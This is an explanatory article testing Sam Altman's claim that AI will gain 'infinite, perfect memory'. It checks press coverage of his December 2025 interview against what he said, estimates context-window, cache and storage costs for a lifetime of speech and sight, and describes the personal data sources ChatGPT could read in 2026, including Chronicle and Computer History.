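# Sam Altman's claim that "infinite, perfect memory" is AI's next advance

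## What Altman said, and what was reported

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In an interview that the Big Technology Podcast released on 18 December 2025, he said that no human has "infinite, perfect memory" but that AI would remember every detail of a user's life. Several news outlets reported the remark as a forecast of AI's next big breakthrough.

A chatbot's memory is information that the company's software keeps from a person's earlier use and supplies to the AI in later conversations. For example, the software might keep the fact that the person is vegetarian, has a daughter starting school, or asked in March for help with a lease. ChatGPT has had this kind of memory since 2024, and OpenAI launched a much more capable version in June 2026. Altman had something far larger in mind, though how much larger depends on which of the reported words are his.

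### The interview

Alex Kantrowitz, the journalist who hosts the podcast, met Altman at OpenAI's headquarters on Tuesday 16 December. The company was in a "code red", an internal alarm over Gemini 3, the model Google had released in November. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, described the building as on high alert. Altman played this down, telling him that code reds were "relatively low stakes" and fairly frequent, and that OpenAI had called one earlier in the year over the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He said Gemini 3 had not so far done the harm OpenAI feared, though it had exposed some weaknesses in the product.

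The Independent's article on the interview, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough*, gives market figures that help to explain the alarm. ChatGPT had around 800 million users, but its share of the market for AI apps had dropped from 87 to 71 per cent in a year, while Google's had roughly tripled to more than 15 per cent.

The episode notes, Big Technology Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2025), list a chapter called "AI Memory and Personalization" from 14:28 to 17:14, less than three minutes of the hour-long episode, between chapters on ChatGPT's interface and AI companionship.

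In the passage that The Independent quoted, Altman compared AI with the best personal assistant in the world. He said that even such a person can't remember every word their employer has ever said, have read every document the employer has written, or watch all of the employer's work every day. (The version Kantrowitz printed also includes every email.) Altman said that no human has "infinite, perfect memory" and predicted that AI is "definitely gonna be able to do that". He immediately added that, for now, AI's memory was "still very crude, very early".

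He also said that memory was in its "GPT-2 era", according to Tech Health Science's *OpenAI's artificial intelligence wants to remember every detail of your life* (2025). The quotations in that account seem to have been translated into another language and back into English, so they are reliable only for the gist.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. It was a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and it could write a few fluent paragraphs before becoming incoherent. At a May 2025 event, transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025), Altman recalled that OpenAI had released GPT-2 and "not that much had happened". GPT-3 followed in 2020, and people built almost no businesses on it except copywriting services. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

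The comparison to GPT-2 implies that memory will improve steeply, but also that a useful product is some way off, since ChatGPT came out more than three years after GPT-2. A figure of speech is too loose to give a timetable, but this one would be an odd choice for a technology that was twelve months from perfection.

### What the press added

The Independent opened by reporting that Altman had predicted the next big breakthrough towards superhuman AI would come when AI systems gained "infinite, perfect memory", but only those last three words are a quotation. In the quoted passage, Altman describes a better assistant. None of his remarks on memory that the paper quoted contains the word "superhuman" or links memory to superhuman intelligence. The episode's running order is also weak evidence against this link, since the chapter on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence starts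 at 54:05, almost 37 minutes after the memory chapter ends.

The 2026 target also rests on a paraphrase. The Independent wrote that OpenAI "was working towards reaching this point in 2026", but included no quotation to support the year. The clause could mean that OpenAI expected to get there in 2026 or that it would spend 2026 on the work. Daily Pakistan chose the first reading and reported that the company was "targeting 2026 for achieving it". Its story also reworded the quotations, changing "infinite" to "unlimited" and replacing DeepSeek, in Altman's remark about earlier competition, with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The sentence in Tech Health Science about AI remembering every detail of a life gives no year, only a prediction that the time will come.

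IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Wants to Remember Everything* said the next giant jump would come from memory, not smarter thinking, and The Independent's subheading suggested that AI firms might be concentrating on the wrong thing. Neither outlet quoted Altman comparing memory with reasoning. The Independent reported that memory was the development he was most looking forward to, while Tech Health Science called it one of the things he was most excited about. Being excited about a feature is different from predicting that it will arrive next, or that it will matter more than everything else under development.

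Kantrowitz, who was in the room, was more careful than the newspapers. Kantrowitz's *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future* (2025), published two days after the episode, says the aim is for ChatGPT to remember "almost everything about us if we choose", but leaves open whether this will succeed. It adds Kantrowitz's own suggestion that such a memory, if it works, could make ChatGPT very hard to leave.

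Without the additions, Altman's claim is an undated forecast of what AI will be able to do. It is still a large claim, but how large depends on what "that" refers to in "definitely gonna be able to do that". If it refers to "infinite, perfect memory", the nearest phrase, Altman promised memory with no limit and no errors. It could also refer to the whole list of things an assistant can't do, such as reading every document and keeping up with every day's work. A system could do all of that with a finite memory that sometimes gets things wrong. The looser reading is probably closer to what a person means in conversation. The literal reading made the headlines, and it is the one to test first, because the looser claim could still be true if the literal one is false.

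### Why a model starts from nothing

A language model on its own remembers nothing about the people who use it. The reason lies in how it produces text.

The model works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one and adds it to the run, and the model computes again, until the answer is complete. At each step the model supplies

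$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n;\ \theta)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the very large set of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Training fixes the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The number of tokens that the model can take into account at one time is its context window, which puts a ceiling on $n$.

The formula allows only two kinds of chatbot memory. Either the model's weights change after it interacts with a user, or the remembered material is included among the tokens as text.

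Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT on Monday that she is training for a marathon and asks for a running plan. The model seems to remember the marathon during that conversation, but only because the software puts the earlier messages back into the context window each time she writes. On Friday she opens a new conversation and asks what to have for breakfast. Monday's messages are not in the window and did not change the model's weights, so without a memory feature she gets the answer a stranger would get. With a memory feature, the software has saved a note about the marathon and puts it in the window with her question, where the model processes it like any other text.

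IBTimes UK reported both that ChatGPT can recall previous conversations up to a limit and that each interaction begins like new. The two statements are consistent because ChatGPT the product can recall earlier conversations even though the model inside it starts fresh every time.

### A whole life in the window

Altman had stated a definite preference between the two routes seven months earlier. At AI Ascent, an event that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital holds for founders, an audience member asked him in May 2025 whether giving models extra training for particular applications was a stopgap. According to the transcript Sequoia published, Altman described his platonic ideal as a "very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context" that holds the user's whole life. The context would include every conversation the user has ever had, every book and email they have read, everything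 they have looked at, and data from other services, and it would keep growing throughout their life. A company could do the same with its own data.

In Altman's ideal, the weights $\theta$ never change and are the same for everyone. Only the tokens differ from one user to another. A trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion English words. Altman acknowledged, "We can't get there today," and said he thought of anything else as a compromise on the ideal.

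In this answer Altman describes a mechanism, which he does not do in the quoted remarks from December. The answer also fits poorly with the headline contrast between memory and reasoning, because his ideal is a reasoning model that can reason efficiently across the whole of that context. Without that ability, the model could hold a trillion tokens of someone's life, but the user would still have to do the thinking.

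The last audience question that day bears on the disputed date. The questioner asked where most of the value would come from over the next twelve months and offered advanced memory as the first possibility. Altman didn't address memory. He answered that the value would come from more infrastructure, smarter models, and the work of fitting AI into society. He then predicted that AI agents would do work in 2025, especially coding, that AI would make or assist large scientific discoveries in 2026, and that robots would become economically serious in 2027. He called this an off-the-cuff guess, and he may have changed his mind over the next seven months, but at the time he associated 2026 with science.

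Altman also told the same audience that college students use ChatGPT like an operating system and don't really make life decisions without asking it. He said it has the context on every person in their lives, and he credited memory with "a real change there". In August 2025, less than two weeks after the rocky launch of GPT-5, he was already promoting its successor, which was to have greater memory, according to Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman just teased GPT‑6*, which relayed the news from the broadcaster CNBC. Tom's Guide quoted him as saying, "People want models that remember things over time". That statement is about what customers want, which is not evidence for the claim he added in the December interview about what is possible.

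### The questions inside the claim

"AI will remember every detail of your life" combines several claims, some of which could prove true and others false. The marathon runner is a convenient test case for considering them separately.

- What gets recorded? She typed her running plan into ChatGPT, but her doctor warned her about her knee in a room with no microphone. No system can remember what nothing has captured, and "every word you've ever said" takes in a great deal that never passes through a computer. In the December interview, as Kantrowitz reported, Altman also described a family of devices that would be aware of the user's surroundings and the people nearby, which would be one way to close the gap.

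- How much can a model hold? "Infinite" is a statement about capacity, and the trillion-token window gives it a number that can be set against the windows of real models and the size of a real life.

- Which parts reach the model when she asks a question? Unless the whole record fits in the window, something has to search it and choose. According to the experts whom IBTimes UK cited, a bigger window is not enough by itself, and long-term memory needs systems that index material, retrieve it and update it. For a question about breakfast the marathon is relevant and the lease is not. A question about moving house would reverse that.

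- Is what comes back correct? "Perfect" covers more than faithful storage. If she injures her knee in June and gives up running, the note from Monday is still an accurate copy of what she said, and it is now false.

- Does she get better answers? An assistant that knows about the marathon may give better advice about breakfast. It may also drag running into a question about her tax return, or tell her what someone with her hopes would like to hear.

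- Who controls the record? She may want to read it, correct it, delete the part about her knee, or take all of it to another company. Her employer, a court or an advertiser may have an interest in it too.

Whether memory is the next leap is a separate question, because memory could improve in all these ways while another advance, in reasoning or in the ability to carry out long tasks, changed AI more. The evidence includes the models and products of 2026 and what Altman emphasized most in his interviews between July and October of that year.

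## "Infinite": how much of a life a model can hold

The capacity of an assistant's memory can mean how much material the system keeps or how much of it the model can take into account in one answer. A lifetime of words is easy to store, since it fits on a phone, but it is hard for a model to use all of it when answering a question about breakfast. How hard depends on where the memory is. A fact about the marathon runner can be in the context window, in a store outside the model that software searches, or in the model's weights.

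### A lifetime of talk in tokens

*Are Women Really (Not) More Talkative Than Men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) pooled 631,030 short audio recordings from 2,197 people, who wore a recorder that switched on at intervals, to estimate how many words people speak a day. Men averaged 11,950 and women 13,349, and individuals ranged from about 100 to more than 120,000. The daily average fell from about 16,000 words to about 13,000 between 2005 and 2018, according to *Do women talk more than men?* (Blue, 2025), the University of Arizona's account of the research.

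At 13,000 words a day and three quarters of a word per token, 80 years come to

$$13{,}000 \times 365.25 \times 80 \approx 380 \text{ million words} \approx 507 \text{ million tokens}$$

At about six bytes a word, the transcript takes up 2.3 gigabytes. This rough estimate counts babies as talking as much as adults and leaves out everything the person heard or read. A transcript for the most talkative participant in the study would take up about nine times as much space, which is still very little.

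Running that transcript through a model costs much more than storing it. In September 2026, *Context window and pricing comparison*, an online price list, showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, with a context window of 1.05 million tokens. One pass over the transcript would cost about $5,000, and the transcript would have to be split into more than 480 parts to fit the window. With the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, listed at 20 cents per million input tokens, one pass would cost about $100.

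### In the context window

A fact gets into the window as text and reaches the answer through attention, the operation by which a model relates tokens to one another. A model is a stack of layers. In each layer, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query $q_i$ of the current token with the key $k_j$ of each earlier token, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix the values:

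$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of each list. If the runner's messages from Monday are in the window on Friday, a query from "breakfast" can match the key for "marathon", and the value stored with that key feeds into the answer. Nobody had to decide on Monday that the marathon would matter, which is the main attraction of the window and of the trillion-token version that Altman called his ideal.

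The first difficulty is the amount of computation. *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (Dotson, 2026) explains that with dense attention, the traditional kind, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. Going from one million tokens to 507 million multiplies the comparisons by about 257,000. Prices have reflected this extra computation, though less uniformly than they used to. In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI charged more for prompts above 272,000 tokens and Google for those above 200,000, while Anthropic had just extended its standard price to a million tokens.

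The second cost is space. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software keeps them in the AI chip's fast memory and avoids computing them again. Engineers call this the key-value cache, or attention cache. Its size is

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times L \times H \times d \times b$$

The 2 is for the key and the value. $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values within a layer), $d$ the length of each list and $b$ the number of bytes per number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, gives eight heads, lists of 128 numbers and two bytes per number as a common configuration. With 80 layers, as in Meta's Llama 3 70B, the formula gives 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes, per token.

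A lifetime of talk then needs about 165 terabytes of fast memory, roughly 70,000 times the size of the transcript. Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip, has a little under 200 gigabytes, so one person's cache would fill more than 800 of these chips.

### Compressing the cache and reading less of it

That sum is for a conventional design, and designs have changed quickly. In September 2026 DeepSeek published the full configuration of an open-weight model (one anybody can download) in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. The long-range part of the model's cache takes 890 bytes per token, about 1/370 of the conventional 320 kilobytes.

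The published settings show where the savings come from. Only four of the model's 40 layers make their own long-range cache. Most of the others reuse one of these four, and the first two use none. Three of the four caches merge each pair of tokens into one entry, so the model stores $3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 1 = 2.5$ entries per token. Each entry is a single list of 512 numbers that serves as both key and value. At four bits per number, plus scaling factors, it takes 288 bytes. A short key used for searching adds 68 bytes per entry, so the total is $2.5 \times (288 + 68) = 890$ bytes per token.

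At that rate, a lifetime of talk would need about 450 gigabytes, which would fit on three B200s, not counting the model's own weights. This is an extrapolation, since the model accepts at most a million tokens.

The cache has shrunk steeply across DeepSeek's own models. For a window of a million tokens, vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running models, estimates that a model built like DeepSeek V3.2 needs 83.9 gibibytes and V4 needs 9.62. V4.1-Flash needs less than one, partly because it stores numbers at lower precision. At the May 2025 event, according to Sequoia Capital's transcript, Altman said that there were probably a few tenfold or hundredfold gains from better algorithms left, though "not very many". DeepSeek has achieved close to a hundredfold gain in cache size.

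A smaller cache does not by itself reduce the number of comparisons. To reduce them, developers use sparse attention, in which the model computes full attention over only a small part of the text. In V4.1-Flash, a lightweight indexer scores the stored entries against the current query and selects the 512 with the highest scores. The model then attends to those and to the 128 most recent tokens. In the second half of the network, the first indexer also selects at most 16,384 positions, and later indexers search only those. As a result, increasing the context 256-fold, from 4,000 tokens to a million, adds only a quarter to the computation for each new token. Computation still rises with length because one layer in the second half has to scan the whole context.

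The drawback is that each selection covers little of the text. 512 entries are about one in 2,000 of a million, and would be about one in a million of a lifetime of talk. Several layers make their own selections, and the model selects again for each token it writes, so a long answer can draw on many more than 512 entries. But if the indexer never selects the sentence about the runner's knee, the model answers as if that sentence were not in the window. DeepSeek lists selection errors among the possible causes of failure in cases it has not tested.

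The untuned version of V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 per cent on LongBench-V2, a test of questions about long documents. Its predecessor, whose cache is four times larger, scored 44.7 per cent. Compression did no visible harm on this test, but the new model also has almost twice as many parameters, which may have made up for some loss.

Other developers have used sparse attention on far longer texts. *MSA* (2026), from the company EverMind AI, describes a method called Memory Sparse Attention. The researchers trained a model on texts of 64,000 tokens, then ran it on two older Nvidia A800 chips with texts of up to 100 million tokens. Performance fell by less than 9 per cent as the text grew from 16,000 tokens to 100 million. The tests included answering questions about long texts and finding planted sentences, a much narrower range of tasks than advising someone about their life.

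The researchers described 100 million tokens as approaching the estimated capacity of human lifelong memory. By the calculation above, that is also about 16 years of one person's talk. Both can be true because people don't remember everything they say word for word. A machine could therefore match human memory in size and still fall well short of remembering every word a person says in a lifetime.

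0G Labs, an AI and blockchain company, rebuilt the method in a larger model, 0GM-2.0, and put it on sale on 3 December 2026. *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model can draw on up to 120 million tokens and controls when it retrieves earlier information. On MuSiQue, a test that requires connecting two to four separate facts, 0GM-2.0 scored 4.48 out of 5, up from 2.69 for the original version. Researchers had tested the original at up to 4 billion parameters and 0GM-2.0 has 35 billion, so size may account for some of the gain. Riley's article does not say how long the test histories were, so the scores don't show how well the model performs with 120 million tokens.

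### What late-2026 models can hold, and what video adds

The leading general models offer context windows of about a million tokens, and a few smaller companies offer more. In December 2026 the start-up Subquadratic released Savant, which accepts 4 million tokens. The company had launched in May with a 12-million-token model, but its chief executive told Dotson that he wanted customers to get used to the smaller size first. Mirendil (2026), another start-up, says its coding model Fern holds up to 10 million tokens, enough for "days of an agent's work".

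A million tokens is about eight weeks of talk, but sight takes far more tokens than speech. V4.1-Flash's image component cuts a picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and merges them nine at a time, so a full-size picture of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels becomes $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ tokens. One such picture per second over a 16-hour waking day makes 59 million tokens, about 3,400 times as many as the day's speech. Over 80 years, the total is 1.7 trillion. With pictures of 544 by 544 pixels, the smallest size DeepSeek used in the later stages of training, the 80-year total is about 0.3 trillion.

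| Capacity in tokens | Example | Talk, at 13,000 words a day | Sight, at one full-size picture a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 weeks | 16 minutes |
| 4 million | Savant | 7½ months | 65 minutes |
| 10 million | Fern | 19 months | 2¾ hours |
| 120 million | 0GM-2.0 | 19 years | 2 waking days |
| 1 trillion | Altman's ideal | 158,000 years | 46 years |

The last column applies DeepSeek's rate to every system, whether or not it accepts pictures.

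Altman's figure of a trillion tokens is about right for a record of a life that includes, as his did, everything the user has ever looked at. It is far more than speech alone would need, since it would hold everything about 2,000 people say in their lifetimes. It is about a million times the context window of a leading model in December 2026.

Storing the video would still be feasible. At a modest one megabit per second, 80 years of waking life would take up about 210 terabytes, which fits on ten or so large hard drives. But the attention cache for 1.7 trillion tokens, even at 890 bytes per token, would need 1.5 petabytes of fast memory, as much as about 8,000 B200 GPUs have.

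### Accuracy as the window fills

A window's advertised size is the amount of text the model accepts, which can be more than it uses well. The attention formula suggests one reason. Suppose one token in the window is relevant, and its score is 10 points higher than that of every other token. Among 10,000 tokens, the relevant one gets 69 per cent of the weight. Among a million, it gets 2 per cent, because the many small weights on irrelevant tokens add up. Longer windows therefore make the task harder, but real models have many layers and heads to compensate, and the lead needed to hold half the weight grows only with the logarithm of the length, from 9 points for 10,000 tokens to 14 for a million and 20 for a lifetime of talk.

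Early tests found the decline. *Needle Threading* tested 17 leading models, and many had an effective context limit well below the advertised one. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) popularised a name for the problem and added that it might be worse in real applications, which are more complex than tests. Their employer, Chroma, sells retrieval software and so stands to gain if long context windows perform poorly.

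Models improved sharply in early 2026. On MRCR v2, which hides facts in a long text and requires the exact answer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 per cent with a million tokens, up from about 18.5 for earlier versions, according to the news site Aigazine. Aigazine also reported that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost accuracy as the input grew. Even the best model at the time therefore failed about a fifth of a test that consists mostly of looking things up. Newer models have since replaced all three.

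Savant scored higher on retrieval than on reasoning. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 92.6 per cent at 4 million tokens on RULER, which mainly tests whether a model can find and track planted items, and 68 per cent on LongBench-V2, where the questions need more reasoning. The model took 10.28 seconds to begin answering with a million tokens and 45 seconds with 4 million. Time therefore grew only slightly faster than length, whereas the number of comparisons in dense attention would have grown sixteenfold. At the same rate, the model would take more than an hour and a half to process a lifetime of talk before it began to answer.

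Businesses seem cautious about filling the window. Subquadratic's chief executive told Dotson that the firms it works with typically use 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because his company sells longer windows, but such caution would be sensible given the test results.

### In a store outside the model

The usual alternative, called retrieval-augmented generation, is to keep the record on ordinary disks and put only the relevant parts in the window. In a typical system, the software cuts the record into passages of a few hundred words. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. When the runner asks about breakfast, the software turns her question into an embedding too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and copies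 their text into the window. The model then draws on them through attention, as it does with anything else in the window.

An ordinary computer can index and search a lifetime of talk, which makes about a million passages of 500 tokens each. If each passage's embedding has 1,000 numbers at two bytes each, the index takes up about 2 gigabytes, and a search takes well under a second. The store can grow as long as somebody pays for more disks. If the software retrieves 20 passages, the model processes 10,000 tokens, or 0.002 per cent of the record.

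The other 99.998 per cent has no effect on the answer, so the answer depends on what the search finds. Search works well when the question resembles the passage that answers it. But if the runner asks why she is so tired in the evenings, the explanation may lie in her training plan, a new job that starts at seven and a remark about skipping lunch. None of these passages is about tiredness, and none explains it alone. 0G Labs told Riley that retrieval systems can struggle when an answer depends on details scattered through a long history. Dotson describes a related weakness, which is that people who cut their data down to suit the questions they expect will lack what they need for a different one.

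0G Labs tested 0GM-2.0, using its built-in memory, against Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which all used the same retrieval system. Although 0GM-2.0 is a small model, it beat the others on seven of ten tests. This is some evidence for built-in memory, but 0G Labs chose the retrieval system its rivals had to use.

A comparison based on real people's histories gave a more mixed result. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used years of Amazon reviews by individual users to test how well models could predict what each user would do next. In one condition, the model got the history directly in its context window. In others, one of five memory systems stored the history and selected from it. The tasks included predicting a user's star rating for a product and ranking products by how much they would interest the user.

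For books, GPT-5 predicted ratings best with the full history, missing by 0.33 stars on average, against 0.42 with a memory system called Mem0 and 0.36 with one called LoCoMo. But it did worst at ranking with the full history, scoring 0.146 out of 1 for its top choice, against 0.184 with Mem0 and 0.232 with LoCoMo. Claude 4 Sonnet did better on both tasks with either memory system than with the full history. These are 2025 models, and later ones handle long inputs better. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that an assistant that sees the whole record will always predict its user's preferences better than one that sees a good selection. Zhang and colleagues concluded that all the methods were far from satisfying users.

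ChatGPT's own memory also reaches the model as text, which a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming prepares from the user's past chats.

### In the weights

The third possibility is to train the user's life into the model. The software takes Monday's conversation as training text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

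$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\ \text{Monday's conversation})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ sets the step size. After enough repetitions, the marathon leaves a trace in the weights. On Friday the model can then mention it without searching for it or having it in the context window. The memory takes up no room there, however long the runner's history becomes.

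A lifetime of talk is a small amount of text to train a model on, about 0.001 per cent of the 45 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. Storing a separate copy of the model for each user would be a problem, though, because its 552 billion main parameters take up at least 276 gigabytes at four bits each. Developers can avoid most of that storage with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers, for example, the addition can be two tables of 5,120 by 16, which together have 0.6 per cent as many numbers.

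The bigger weakness is reliability. Training blends each fact into the same numbers, or weights, that hold everything else the model has learned. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the untuned V4.1-Flash got 42.3 per cent exactly right, and DeepSeek's much larger V4-Pro got 55.2. Those questions concern public facts, which may appear in many documents, whereas the runner may have mentioned her doctor's warning only once. A fact in the weights also has no separate location, so the software can't simply delete the sentence about her knee. Training on new material can also damage what the model learned before.

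Google researchers have tried to get round this with a part of the model that keeps learning while the rest stays fixed. Their Titans design, which they published at the end of 2024, pairs ordinary attention over recent text with a small neural network that serves as long-term memory. As each token $x_t$ arrives, the model updates the memory network $M$. Leaving out one refinement, the rule is

$$M_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\, M_{t-1} - \beta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1};\ x_t)$$

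The error $\ell$ measures how badly the memory predicts the value that goes with the token's key. A surprising token produces a large error and so changes the memory a lot, while a predictable one barely changes it. The factor $\alpha_t$ makes older content fade. In tests of finding a fact hidden in a long text, Titans worked on texts of more than 2 million tokens and was more accurate than the other designs tested.

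In November 2025 Google followed this with Nested Learning, an approach that treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Its test model, Hope, has a range of memories, some of which change faster than others. In experiments with small models, Hope did better than Titans and a standard transformer at predicting text, and better than Titans at finding hidden facts in long inputs.

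V4.1-Flash has a 196-billion-parameter memory component called Engram, but DeepSeek fills it during training, and it does not record anything about the person using the model.

A memory stored in a model's weights has a strict upper limit, regardless of how the model learns. A network of $N$ weights with $b$ bits each can be in at most $2^{Nb}$ different states. Once there are more possible life histories than states, at least two histories must produce the same state, and no later question can reveal which one occurred. A model with a fixed number of weights can therefore run indefinitely, but it will eventually have to lose some of the information it was given.

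### What "infinite" can mean

"Infinite" is a fair description of storage in the everyday sense of the word. A store outside the model has no built-in limit, and a lifetime of text is so small that a limit would hardly matter. Enough drives could hold even a lifetime of video.

The amount a model can consult at once is not infinite. Dense attention covers everything in the context window, but the window has a limited length. Sparse attention and retrieval can reach much further back because they use only a small part of the record at each step. How much this matters depends on the question. "What did my doctor tell me about my knee?" needs one passage, and a system that finds it will seem to have unlimited memory. The answer to "Have I become more anxious since I changed jobs?" depends on thousands of remarks, most of them unimportant on their own.

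An assistant can still answer the second kind of question by working through the record one window at a time and taking notes. This removes the fixed limit, but the time and expense then grow with the length of the life, and the final answer depends on the notes. Preparing the notes in advance makes the answer quick, but the software then has to select what to keep before anyone has asked the question.

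## "Every detail of your life": what would have to be recorded

Capture means recording what a person says, reads or does so that software can recall it later. Even with a context window of a trillion tokens, ChatGPT can't recall the doctor's warning if the marathon runner doesn't mention it and it appears in no record that ChatGPT can read.

Most of the documents and emails on Altman's December list are already digital, so ChatGPT only needs access to them. Spoken words are lost unless a microphone records them. Much of people's work happens on a screen, but for a long time ChatGPT received only the parts they typed, pasted or uploaded.

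### What ChatGPT could read by late 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) include the following sources of personal material, with the dates on which they arrived or became more widely available.

| Source | What ChatGPT can use | Dates in 2026 | What the user must do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Conversations with ChatGPT | New memory system from 4 June | Nothing, unless they want to turn memory off |
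| Mail and calendar | Gmail, Outlook mail, Google Calendar, iCloud | Several Google accounts at once from 28 August; iCloud from 27 October | Connect each account |
| Files | Uploads, Google Drive, Box, Dropbox, SharePoint | Browsing of Drive from 13 August, the other three from 10 September | Upload the file or connect the service |
| Messages | iMessage, SMS and RCS texts, on Macs with Apple's own chips | 20 August | Set up the Apple Messages plugin |
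| Health | Medical records and Apple Health data, for adults in the US | 23 July | Connect the records |
| Money | Bank accounts, spending, investments and credit reports, in the US | Pro subscribers from 15 May, Plus from 26 June, free users from 2 October | Connect the accounts |
| Meetings | Notes on what people say | 29 September, in beta | Set up the Meetings plugin |
| Computer activity | Clicks, typing and switches between apps | 13 August | Turn on Computer History, which is off by default |

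ChatGPT's memory draws on chats unless the user turns memory off or opens a temporary chat. The user has to approve every other source, but often only once. On 14 September OpenAI changed the default for new health connections so that ChatGPT can use the data whenever it is relevant, without asking each time. OpenAI said it did this because more than 70 per cent of people using the health feature had already chosen to allow such use. ChatGPT still asks before a sensitive action, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data.

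ChatGPT can read a mailbox without remembering what is in it. When the runner asks when her lease ends, ChatGPT can search her mail, put the landlord's message in the context window and answer. The record stays with the mail provider, so if she deletes the message, a later search of the mailbox won't find it. But once the lease has come up in a chat, OpenAI's dreaming process can turn it into a memory that remains after she deletes the message.

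Most of these sources are records that other companies already keep. The runner's clinic may have noted that she should rest her knee, and if she connects her medical records, ChatGPT can read the note. But the note doesn't include the doctor's exact words or how worried he sounded.

The Meetings plugin and Computer History go further by creating records that did not exist before. The plugin listens to a meeting, writes a summary with a to-do list, and deletes the audio once the notes are ready. Deleting the audio protects the people who spoke, but it also prevents anyone from checking the notes against what they said. Since 6 October, paying users have also been able to upload their own recordings of meetings, interviews or lectures for ChatGPT to transcribe.

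### Chronicle: a record made from screenshots

Altman describes an assistant that watches all of its employer's work every day. Two OpenAI systems come closest to this. OpenAI released the earlier one, Chronicle, in April 2026 as an experimental feature of its coding agent, Codex. It was available only to Pro subscribers with Macs outside the EU, the UK and Switzerland.

OpenAI had already tried something narrower, covering only web browsing, in its browser Atlas. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*, Atlas summarised the pages a person visited, used the summaries to update a set of "browser memories", and deleted the page contents straight away and the summaries within seven days. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026.

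Chronicle could capture anything visible on the screen. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Chronicle*, the software took screenshots and saved them in a temporary folder on the Mac. It periodically started a brief Codex session, which processed selected screenshots on OpenAI's servers, along with the text in them, times and file locations. The session wrote memories, which were notes about what the user had been doing, and the software saved them on the Mac as plain text. While Chronicle was running, it deleted screenshots more than six hours old.

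OpenAI said it did not train its models on the screenshots, and did not keep them on its servers after processing unless the law required it. But if Codex used a note in a later session and the user's settings allowed it, OpenAI could use the note's contents to improve its models.

Chronicle was meant to save people from repeatedly explaining their work. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* gives the example of an error message, which Codex could learn about from Chronicle's memories without the user pasting it in. Chronicle's notes could also direct Codex to a document the user had been working from. Codex could then read the document itself, which is more reliable than using a summary of a picture of it.

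### Computer History: a record made from actions

On 13 August 2026 OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, which it described as a rebuilt system and not just a new name. Computer History records what the user does and information from the Mac's accessibility system, which apps use to describe the contents of their windows to tools such as screen readers for blind people. It takes no screenshots. *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026) gives the fullest account of the process.

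1. The user turns the feature on and chooses which apps and websites to include. The separate Memories setting must be on too.
2. As she works, the software writes clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and app switches to temporary files on her Mac. It keeps these event files for up to 48 hours.
3. From time to time, a short-lived Codex session on OpenAI's servers turns the events into written summaries. OpenAI says that it does not keep the event files after processing unless the law requires it, and does not train on them.
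4. The software saves the resulting notes on the Mac as plain text, where they stay until she deletes them. It also shows the summaries in a timeline, grouped by day and time, with a title and the apps involved. Some entries suggest automating a task that she keeps repeating.
5. When she later asks ChatGPT about her work, the software can put relevant notes and events into the context window. OpenAI may use that chat to improve its models if her settings allow it.

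Computer History never includes private browsing, and it cannot access the microphone or the computer's audio. Users can pause it, exclude an app, delete single entries, or clear the last ten minutes, the last hour, the last day or the entire history. They can also view individual memory files from the settings page, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*.

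At launch, the feature was open to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In a company, an administrator has to allow it before employees can turn it on. On 20 August, a week after the launch, OpenAI extended it to Pro users in the European countries it had left out.

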